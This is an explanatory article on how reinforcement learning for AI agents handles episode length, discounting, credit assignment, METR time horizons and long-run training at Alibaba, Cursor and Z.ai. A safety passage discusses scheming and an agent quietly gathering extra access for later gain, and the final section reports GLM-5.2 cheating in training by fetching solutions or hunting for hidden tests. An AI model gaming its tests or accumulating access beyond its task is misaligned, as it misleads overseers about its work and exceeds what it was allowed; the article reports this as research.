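# Is reinforcement learning for AI agents moving toward longer episodes and undiscounted rewards?

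## What "longer horizon" can mean in training an agent

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make behaviour followed by high reward more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) dates the large-scale use of this method on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to 2022. Developers first used it to improve single replies of about 500 tokens, the word fragments in which these models read and write. They then applied it to long chains of mathematical reasoning and, since 2024, to agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a typical agent's attempt in training involves 10 to more than 100 exchanges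 with its tools and routinely runs to 100,000 tokens or more.

Horizons in this sequence are clearly getting longer in some sense, but it is harder to tell whether training also rewards behaviour over a longer span. "Horizon" can refer to at least five different quantities, and a developer can lengthen one without changing the others. The easiest way to distinguish them is to follow a single agent through training.

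### One agent, three hours, one score

Suppose an agent has to build a small software repository (a folder of code with its documentation) from a written specification. In each turn, the model writes a command, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. After 300 turns and three hours, the agent signals that it is finished. A hidden test suite then runs once, and the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

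Training alternates between what Wolfe's *Agentic RL* calls rollouts and policy updates. During rollouts, the current model attempts each task several times, each time in an isolated copy of the environment, so that changes made in one attempt, such as deleting a file, don't affect the others. During the policy update, the algorithm uses the recorded attempts and their rewards to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each next token is. The updated model then begins a new batch of attempts in clean copies of the environment.

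An episode (or rollout) is one complete attempt, from the first prompt to the score, such as the whole three-hour build. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common arrangement for agents in which the last token of the episode receives the reward and every earlier token receives zero. So the only training signal for a decision at turn 20 is a score that arrives after turn 300.

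To get from that number to turn 20, the algorithm computes a return, the sum of the rewards that it credits to an action:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + γ³·rₜ₊₃ + …

Here t is the step at which the action happens, each r is the reward at one step, and the sum runs to the end of the episode. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. When every reward except the last is zero, the return is the final score times γ raised to the number of steps remaining. If γ is 1, the return is undiscounted and turn 20 gets as large a share of the final score as turn 300, while if γ is below 1, earlier turns get a smaller share than later ones.

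With a discount factor γ below 1, a reward counts for less the further off it is. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015), which introduced a technique that many later training recipes use, notes that this discounting amounts to dropping effects that arrive much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps after the action. This number of steps, called the effective horizon, is 100 at γ = 0.99 and infinite at γ = 1.

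There are two reasons to discount rewards. The first is that if a process never stops, the plain sum of its rewards can be infinite, and a discount keeps it finite. Language-model training doesn't have this problem because its episodes end, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets the discount factor γ to 1.0. The second reason is to reduce noise. Schulman and colleagues want to maximise the undiscounted total and use γ only to steady the estimates, accepting some bias against late effects. A published γ below 1 is therefore weak evidence that its developer wanted an agent that favours quick rewards, though it biases training against slow payoffs whatever the developer intended.

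### From one score to a correction for each action

A return on its own is a poor guide to which actions to reinforce. If the agent passes the tests nine times in ten whatever it does at turn 20, one more pass gives almost no evidence about whether its action at that turn was good. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected, to set how strongly the update reinforces that action. The methods in use differ mainly in how they estimate the expected return.

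One option is to train a critic, a learned model that predicts the return from the current state (for the repository, from everything that has happened up to a given turn). Say the agent settles on a database layout at turn 20. The critic's prediction of a pass was 0.5 just before that choice and is 0.6 just after it, and three hours later the tests do pass. Judged by the outcome, with no discounting, the advantage of the choice is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Judged by the critic's next prediction, it is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Schulman and colleagues blend the two kinds of judgment with a trace parameter, lambda (λ), also between 0 and 1:

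Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(s) is the critic's prediction of the return from state s, and δ is the change in that prediction over one step, counting any reward received along the way. At λ = 1 the sum equals the observed return minus the critic's starting prediction. At λ = 0 only the first term remains, so the estimate depends on the critic's prediction one step later. The observed return is unbiased but noisy, because 280 other turns also affected it. The critic's predictions fluctuate less but may be wrong.

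Gamma (γ) and lambda (λ) have different effects in that formula. Schulman and colleagues show that γ below 1 biases the result however good the critic is, whereas λ below 1 biases it only when the critic is inaccurate. With a good critic and a low λ, the choice at turn 20 can still get proper credit for a pass at turn 300, because the critic's prediction rose as soon as the agent made the choice.

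The other option is to use a group-relative method, which needs no critic because it scores each episode against other attempts at the same task. The best known is GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question (64 in that work). It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of the answer as its advantage. If four of eight attempts at the repository pass, every token in a passing attempt gets an advantage of +1 and every token in a failing one gets −1.

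Here, the final score affects turn 20 exactly as strongly as turn 300. It has the same effect on turns that had nothing to do with the result, or that nearly ruined it. Zhang points out that in a failed episode, one wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) add in *GEM*, a set of training environments for agents, that applying GRPO to a long interaction means treating the whole interaction as a single action, which in effect fixes γ at 1. A developer who picks a group-relative method has therefore stopped discounting, perhaps without considering it.

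### When time runs out

Truncation means ending an episode at a limit of time, turns or tokens before the task is done. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind a widely used software library for reinforcement learning, distinguishes it from termination, which depends on the state the agent has reached, such as success or failure. In the paper's example of a race, a car heading for a wall as it crosses the finish line loses nothing if the episode terminates there, because the crash never happens. But if the episode is only truncated at that point, the driving is treated as continuing, so the driver should have kept the car on the road.

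A 200-turn limit can also stop the agent partway through building the repository. An algorithm that treats the cutoff as a real ending assigns zero value to everything after it, so the early groundwork gets no credit for what it would have led to. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and later *Gymnasium*, address this by adding the critic's estimate of the future reward. Training can then account for consequences past the cutoff, though these are predicted, not observed. A group-relative method has no critic, so its developer has to score the unfinished repository as it stands or leave the attempt out of the update.

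Published recipes don't always distinguish episodes that finish on their own from episodes that are cut off. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, for instance, defines an episode as running until the model emits its stop token or hits a maximum length. So an episode length in a training report may be how long the work took or the maximum allowed.

### Five quantities

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, criticises the field for using "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" almost interchangeably. In the survey's terms, "long-horizon" describes how many steps a task needs, "long-context" describes how many tokens a model can attend to at once, and "long-term memory" describes whether a system keeps information between steps or sessions. An agent can complete a very long task with a short context by summarising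 as it goes. Training requires further distinctions, because the number of steps in a task doesn't determine what the developer rewards, when the reward is given, or how far back it is credited to earlier actions.

| Quantity | What it measures | In the repository example |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | How long the task takes a skilled human | Two working days, say |
| Episode length | How long one training attempt runs before it receives its score | 300 turns, three hours |
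| Discounting | How much a reward shrinks per step of delay | None, if γ = 1 |
| Reach of credit | How far back from the reward the update reinforces actions, and how selectively | All 300 turns, without distinction, under GRPO |
| Reward delay | The time between an action and the moment its reward is known | Three hours for the first turn, almost none for the last |

News coverage tends to focus on task length, as measured by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR's "time horizon" is the task length at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. It measures how much serial human labour an AI can replace, not how long the AI can work independently, as a note on the measure's limitations from METR (2026) explains. On tasks they complete, agents typically finish several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion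 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would reach by trial and error. The same page explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out. Chen and colleagues instead measure a task's horizon by the number of sequential decisions it requires, so a "long-horizon task" can mean one that takes a person many hours or one that takes many steps.

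Task length, episode length and the span of reward don't always change together. A stronger model might take on a repository that would take a human two weeks to build and still finish in 300 turns and three hours. The task would be five times as long, but the span of reward would be the same. Alternatively, the developer might start each attempt from a saved, half-built repository and train only on the last 50 turns. The finished product would be as large as before, but the episodes would be a sixth as long. Or the developer might add a score at each of ten milestones and credit every turn only with the next one. The run would still last three hours, but each score would credit only the 30 or so turns before it at most.

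The most consequential change would be to score the agent's work later without changing the work itself. Suppose the reward depends on whether the project's maintainers are still using the code a month later. The episode still has 300 turns, but the reward delay grows from three hours to a month, and events throughout that month can affect training. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long study of whether training could produce models that feign good behaviour to gain power, distinguishes the "intuitive episode" from the "incentivized episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developer has chosen to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user. The incentivized episode is the span over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring consequences. In this example, the intuitive episode lasts three hours and the incentivized episode lasts a month.

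These quantities partly depend on each other. Discounting reduces the credit that early turns receive, and anything before the start of the recorded episode receives none. But an increase in one is never enough to show that another has increased.

### Three clocks

Comparisons of length are also confusing because developers measure runs in tokens, turns or hours, and the conversion rates vary a great deal. Zhang cites one software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or about 2,000 tokens a turn. At that rate, the repository build's 300 turns would use about 600,000 tokens. Those turns took three hours, or 36 seconds each on average.

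The discount factor γ applies once per step, so its value is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a step. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes two options, treating each token as a step or treating the agent's entire response in a turn as one. Liu and colleagues list both and add the view, already described, in which the whole interaction is a single step. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. If each token is a step, that covers a twentieth of one turn. If each turn is a step, it covers 100 turns, or an hour of the build. If the whole interaction is one step, there is no delay to discount.

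The discount formula doesn't include elapsed time. A turn counts as one step whether the agent waits 40 minutes for a program to compile or lists the contents of a folder. If a slower test suite makes the build take six hours instead of three, the episode takes twice as long, but the number of turns, the number of tokens and the discount on the final reward don't change. Faster hardware can likewise halve the running time without changing any of them. So reports of agents that "work for hours" and reports of longer training episodes may describe the same change or two unrelated ones.

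### The argument in five premises

The claim that developers are now training agents to act for more distant results is a chain, and each link concerns a different quantity:

1. Demand for agents that can do long tasks is growing.
2. Developers lengthen training episodes to match.
3. They do not discount late rewards.
4. Their credit methods carry a late reward back to early actions.
5. The rewards themselves come later and track lasting results.

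Premise 1 supplies only a motive, since a developer could meet the demand by training on short pieces of work and relying on the model to string them together. Premises 2, 3 and 4 together imply that an action early in a long run is reinforced according to how the run ends. All three could be true of the repository agent, but the reward would still cover only its three-hour run. Only premise 5 extends the reward past the end of the run, to whether the code still works, or still earns money, after the agent has stopped. If premise 5 fails while the others hold, training rewards patience up to the moment of scoring, and what happens afterward has no effect on the reward. Premise 4 can also be met to different degrees. GRPO meets it crudely, by assigning the same final score to every turn.

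The distinction matters for safety because some of the behaviour that worries researchers takes a long time to benefit the agent. At turn 20, for example, an agent might set up an account with more access than the build requires, which is no use for this repository but could help in a later project. If the tests give the same score with or without the account, and the next attempt starts from a clean copy of the environment, then nothing in training directly reinforces the habit, because the benefit comes after the reward window has closed. If the window is extended to include the benefit, training can begin to reward the gradual gathering of influence, provided that credit also gets back to turn 20. A short window does not guarantee short-term goals. *Scheming AIs* points out that a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could still come to value gold coins over all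 time, if that goal happens to score as well in training. Graders can also favour long-term aims inside a short episode, for instance by rewarding an action today because they predict that it will raise a company's profits in years to come. In a separate discussion of long episodes, Carlsmith holds that the length of the episode, and deliberate training on long tasks, do affect how likely a model is to end up with goals that reach beyond the episode.

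## How fast the length of tasks is growing

The usual evidence that demand for long-task agents is growing (premise 1) is METR's chart of time horizons. The chart measures capability rather than demand, but the two are connected because people are unlikely to give an agent a day's work if it loses track of the task after ten minutes.

### From human times to a success curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which is based on how long tasks take people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It averages the times of successful attempts with a geometric mean, so that one very slow attempt counts for less (two and eight hours average to four hours, not five). Every task is self-contained, and a program scores the result. The easiest tasks take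 a few seconds. One of the harder ones, described in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip, which takes a human programmer about eight hours.

An agent then attempts each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time. METR reviews runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring, and fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

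P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and P(t) is the agent's chance of completing it. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P(t) is one half. The exponent b sets how steeply P(t) falls as tasks get longer.

When the curve is shallow, the horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen as the threshold. METR first put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures give a b of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced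 panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that a graph built on it doesn't address reliable performance at all.

Even among tasks about as long as a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies widely. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

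### Seven months or four

In METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR revised its task suite, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (confidence interval 107 to 161). For models released since 2024, the estimate fell to 89 days.

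Most of that change came from the new tasks rather than from new models. When METR re-scored models it had already tested, the scores of some older ones fell (one version of GPT-4 by 57%) and those of some newer ones rose (GPT-5 by 55%), which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new suite better but acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included.

The human times are a weak point too. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation with uncertain human times in place of exact ones. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that lengthens every task by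 the same proportion raises all the horizons without changing the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would change the doubling time as well. This could happen if METR's harder tasks attracted stronger programmers, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data from METR.

Each doubling of task length may also not be an equal increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and refitted the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. In the new fit, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's revised estimates put GPT-4 at under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at 60 minutes. Some of the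 fast growth after 2023 therefore happened in a range where longer tasks were barely harder, but this doesn't explain growth beyond an hour.

### Running out of long tasks

METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't to estimate the model's horizon, and by early 2026 it had too few that the best models couldn't do. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20. In March, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55, as reported in The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or longer, and METR now labels any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

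Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. Lee calculates that one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to make the attempt.

METR nevertheless extended the suite in its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people much longer. The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

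Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon therefore applies to tasks with a checkable answer, and it would be a mistake to extend it to a week of deciding what to work on.

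### The view from inside OpenAI and Google

In autumn 2026, two developers published figures on how agents perform in their own employees' daily work. For its September post *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need and left out those whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish. A person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

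A November post with the same main title gave newer figures for work that agents complete on their own. OpenAI estimated that agents' success rate had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Google released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that these data refute the popular forecasts. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's task length at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

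The lower two rows of this table are a rough check, calculated from OpenAI's percentages by placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing the type of curve METR uses through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
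| Implied length at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

A curve based on two points is crude, and the 80% lengths lie well outside the range those points cover. Still, the October value is close to Naam's. The length at 50% success grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while the length at 80% barely changed. Naam may therefore be right that the length of tasks that models can do dependably is growing slowly, even if METR is right that the 50% horizon is growing fast. Some of the growth may not come from better models. The mix of tasks changed over the period, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

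Even at 50%, a 40-hour week is roughly 18 times as long as 2.2 hours. Much of this gap may arise because the two sides are timing different kinds of workers. METR's human testers start a task without knowing the project, like a new hire, and METR believes its times are probably too long for someone who already knows it. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmer on whom METR's times are based. If the full tenfold difference applied, Naam's gaps of 33 and 41 times would shrink to about three and four. OpenAI's September post mentions only the time "a human" would take, so it is hard to tell how much of this correction applies.

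A defender of METR can also point out that the long horizons in Naam's comparison are projections, not METR measurements. They are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, and a rule of thumb that five extra points double the 80% horizon. METR's own 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which Naam also reports, was about four hours.

The rest of the gap probably reflects the work itself. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a list from METR's original paper of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score them all, none involves other agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalize a mistake. OpenAI's figures vary widely with the kind of work, from 79% success at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when it scores their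 work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Naam replies that this mess is part of the job. His 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, so those problems can't explain the difference. His measure is better for judging how much of its research OpenAI can hand over to agents, because it comes from that research. METR's is better for comparing models across years, because its tasks change only in occasional revisions, while researchers' requests shift from month to month.

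A different METR experiment, from July 2026, gives Naam some support. METR had six models, all older than GPT-6 Astra, try to shorten the training time of a small language model, a problem volunteers had been working on for two years. It then estimated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300. At the hourly rate of $150 that METR assumed, $3,300 pays for at most 22 hours of human work. Several of the models made little or no real progress.

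There is less evidence about demand, and the best of it comes from OpenAI's two posts. According to the September post, researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks more often as the year went on. At list prices, the median researcher's use of agents rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. This supports premise 1, but only for employees of the company that makes the agents, who don't pay to use them.

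### Human hours and training hours

METR tests finished models and measures tasks by how long they take humans, so these figures don't measure the length of training episodes. The horizon can also rise a long way without longer episodes. Lee puts GPT-2, from 2019, at about two seconds and GPT-4, from March 2023, at about four minutes, a 120-fold increase. Both models predate the use of reinforcement learning on agents.

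The doubling time shortened from 2024, as that training got under way, which suggests that the new training helped. The timing doesn't show whether the improvement came from longer episodes, many more short ones, or better tasks and graders. Whether an agent needs long episodes to learn long tasks is a separate question.

The total time agents run can also be a misleading measure of task length. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. That is about 46 hours a day, which is possible only because several agents run at once. A researcher could reach that total with dozens of one-hour jobs.

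## How long training episodes have become

Premise 2 is that developers lengthen training episodes as they pursue agents that can do long tasks, and the lengths they have published have grown. In 2022, an episode was typically a single reply of about 500 tokens, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. By 2025, developers were training agents to fix individual bugs in existing software, which takes tens of exchanges with tools, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues note in *QWENGYRE* (2026). In an example of a job that size from NWQuantum's *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning*, an agent made 32 calls to applications when asked to add dates to a set of file names and move files from other years to the recycle bin.

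In September 2026, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba reported training agents to build entire software repositories. With one model, the average episode lasted 1.93 hours. With a larger model, an episode ran to about 700,000 tokens, or 1,400 times the length of those early replies. The comparison somewhat overstates how much more the agent writes, because totals like this also include the files and test results it reads.

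### Alibaba's repository builds

The work closely resembles the repository example above. Alibaba created its own training tasks and measures progress on NL2RepoBench, a public benchmark for building repositories from written specifications. When an agent stops, a separate Alibaba model, Qwen 3.7-Max, scores the code using tests that the agent didn't write.

The agents work inside Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents, which passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Wang and colleagues leave Claude Code unmodified and record only the model's inputs and outputs. They reason that agents will run in the same harness once deployed, so training in a home-made substitute would prepare the model for the wrong conditions.

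For example, one recorded attempt to build a Python data analysis toolkit of nine packages took 636 calls to the model. The main agent handed parts of the job to sub-agents, which are copies of the model with their own instructions and history. It tried to start four at once, but the harness allowed only two. One sub-agent stopped partway through its assignment. Much later, a test run reported 259 passing tests, but a separate check couldn't find several of the packages, and the main agent started another sub-agent to fill a gap.

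Training only on short excerpts would rarely expose an agent to a problem that surfaces hundreds of steps after it began. This is the best argument for long episodes, since an agent can learn to recover from its own earlier mistakes only if the episode includes both the mistake and the recovery.

### Sixteen attempts at each task

Alibaba uses a version of GSPO, a group-relative method like GRPO, with 16 attempts at each task. Each update uses 32 tasks, or 512 attempts.

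The slowest attempt in each group determines how long the group takes, because none of the 16 attempts can contribute to training until all of them have finished. With the model Qwen 3.6 122B, the average attempt took 1.93 hours, but the slowest in each group took 2.96 hours on average. In 9.51% of groups, the slowest attempt lasted at least four hours.

For Qwen 3.8 2.4T, Alibaba's flagship model, 61.1% of the groups of 16 attempts included at least one that lasted four hours. The share of individual attempts that ran this long could be anywhere from 4%, if each of those groups had just one, to 61%, if all 16 were slow. If slow attempts were spread randomly across groups, the share would be about 6%.

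Some of the difference between the two models may come from their time limits and speed rather than the work itself. Alibaba gave the larger model a longer time limit, but it still hit its limit more often than the smaller model did. The larger model is also 20 times the size, so it may take longer to write each token, which would add hours to an episode without adding turns.

Runs of such uneven length leave processors idle, and most of Wang and colleagues' engineering addresses this problem. In one common arrangement, all the processors run agents and then all switch to updating the model, so they must wait for the last agent to finish. In another, some processors only run agents and the rest only update the model, and the second group is often idle. As attempts finish, QwenGyre moves processors a few at a time from running agents to updating the model, and it redirects the remaining agents'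 requests so they can keep working.

With this system, 48 updates to the flagship model took 75 hours on 192 server nodes, compared with 91 hours for the first arrangement and 135 for the second. The updates used about 24,600 attempts. Time savings of this size matter for premise 2 because they make multi-hour episodes practical for a developer who would otherwise use shorter ones.

### Scoring unfinished repositories

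When time runs out, Alibaba's evaluator examines the files in the workspace and awards a score for the parts that work. The score doesn't depend on how long the attempt took or whether the agent finished. If every unfinished attempt scored zero, an agent that had completed eight of nine packages would get the same score as one that had completed none.

On the 122B model, 6.25% of attempts reached the harness's time limit and still counted in training. Another 0.87% used up the entire time budget, which also covers grading retries, without getting a valid score. Alibaba discards these attempts. A grader crash isn't evidence that the agent did badly, so a score of zero would be misleading.

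Partial scoring favours having working code at the cutoff. Groundwork that would have paid off only later still earns nothing.

Over the 48 updates, the flagship model's score on NL2RepoBench rose from 52.48% to 58.54%. Training on multi-hour episodes evidently works, including on a model of the largest size. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the length of the episodes. Wang and colleagues were comparing speed, so the two other arrangements trained on the same long tasks, and they reached similar scores. Isolating the effect of length would have required a control run that used the same computing power on shorter tasks.

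### Training can also shorten a run

As agents improve, they may need fewer steps to complete the same tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares a coding model before and after reinforcement learning. On the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, the median run fell from 150 steps to 98. On Terminal-Bench 3, which tests work at a command line, it fell from 102 to 78. The trained model also solved tasks that the original had failed. In many of those failures, the original had built most of a feature but missed one requirement.

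Longer episodes therefore come from the developer's choice of tasks rather than from more training alone, and a developer who wants to keep episodes long has to keep finding bigger tasks as the agent speeds up. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, appears to do something like this when training its model, Composer. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor samples harder tasks more often in the later stages of training, and it uses the number of turns and the amount of thinking in an attempt as signs of difficulty. This probably makes the average episode longer, although Composer 2's reward also includes a penalty for length.

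### How compaction works

Until recently, an episode could be no longer than the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. Everything in an agent's history counts towards this limit, including the output of every command. The repository build would need about 600,000 tokens, but Cursor trained the base model for Composer 2 on sequences of at most 256,000.

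Compaction gets around this ceiling by replacing a long history with a summary. Many harnesses already do it for finished products, either by asking a model for a summary or by dropping the oldest text. In both cases, the agent can lose information that it needs later. Cursor's answer was to make the summaries part of training, starting with Composer 1.5. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe the procedure:

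1. The model works on its task until the context reaches a fixed length, such as 40,000 tokens.
2. The harness inserts a request to summarise the conversation so far.
3. The model thinks about what to keep, in a scratch space, and then writes a summary.
4. The harness starts a new context containing the summary, the current plan, the remaining tasks and the number of summaries so far, and the model carries on from there.

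An episode can go through this cycle several times, so it becomes a chain of contexts linked by summaries. When the agent stops, Cursor scores the result once and uses that score for every token the model produced in the chain.

Suppose the repository agent fills three contexts before it finishes and the tests pass. It chose the database layout at turn 20, in the first context, and the last context may mention that choice only in one line of a summary. Cursor applies the final score to all three contexts, so turn 20 gets the same credit as turn 300. If Cursor trained only on the last context, the score could not reinforce the choice of layout.

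The two summaries get that credit too. If the first one omits the database password and the agent later fails as a result, the low score counts against the summary along with everything else in the attempt. Over many attempts, the model learns what to write down. Its training signal for a summary comes entirely from how the rest of the job turns out, so the reward for writing one is delayed.

The length of an episode then depends on the number of summaries rather than the size of the window. If C is the length that triggers a summary, s is the length of the summary and n is the number of contexts in the chain, the total is roughly:

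Total tokens = C + (n − 1)(C − s)

If the model summarizes its context each time it reaches 40,000 tokens, and each summary takes 1,000 tokens, ten contexts hold about 391,000 tokens of work. The 600,000-token repository build would need 16 contexts and 15 summaries, and the model would never process more than 40,000 tokens at once. The formula allows any number of contexts, n, so the practical limits are time and money.

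Cassano and Rush tested the trained summaries on difficult software tasks, with summarising triggered at 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. The baseline was a carefully tuned prompt that was thousands of tokens long and produced summaries of more than 5,000 tokens. Composer needed little more than a one-line request, and its summaries of about 1,000 tokens halved the error that compaction causes. The measurement comes from Cursor's private benchmark, but the result is plausible because the prompt's writers had to guess in advance what any agent might need, while Composer had learned it from the outcomes of its own work.

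In one test, an early version of Composer adapted the video game Doom to run on a simulated processor, a problem that several strong models had failed to solve. Composer worked for 170 turns and summarized more than 100,000 tokens of history in about 1,000. The summary included what the agent had built, which errors it had fixed, and what to check next. It also included the fact that the game was still crashing before it drew a single image.

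### Which parts of a long episode count

Compaction can split a single episode into several records. In Alibaba's training, both the main agent and its sub-agents can compact their histories, and the attempt at the data-analysis toolkit produced ten records. Wang and colleagues give all of an attempt's records the same advantage, but to save computing power they train on at most five of them, starting with the main agent's.

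For the toolkit, a limit of five would include the main agent's two working records, its one summary and two of the sub-agents' six working records. Training would not use the other five, except for any passages they share with the chosen ones. An episode can therefore last for hours while the update directly reinforces only part of it.

On the 122B model, training on up to five records per attempt gave about the same scores over the first 42 updates as training on all of them, and cut the time spent computing each update by a quarter. Training on only one record per attempt gave lower scores, so the sub-agents' work and the summaries evidently contain something worth learning from. This fits Cursor's decision to reward its summaries.

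### What Z.ai has published

Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, lengthened the context window from 200,000 tokens in GLM-5 to 1 million in GLM-5.2. Z.ai says in its announcement, *GLM-5.2* (2026), that it greatly expanded training at this length for coding agents, on work such as large implementations, automated research and complex debugging. The larger window could hold the 600,000-token repository build without a summary.

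Z.ai supports its claim with tests of the finished model. On FrontierSWE, which consists of open-ended projects meant to take from a few hours to tens of hours, GLM-5.2 scored within one percentage point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-Marathon, which includes jobs such as building a compiler, it scored 13 points lower than Opus 4.8, or half as much, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. The long-context training may have helped with both, but the length of the training episodes can't be inferred from either result. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a review of the model, lists the training data and the methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed.

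Z.ai was more open, reporting that GLM-5.2 sometimes cheated during training by downloading solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub or searching the file system for the hidden tests. Z.ai now uses a filter and a second model to detect such actions. When they catch one, the system blocks only that command, returns a dummy response and lets the attempt continue. This is sensible for long episodes, because stopping the attempt would throw away everything the agent had done so far.

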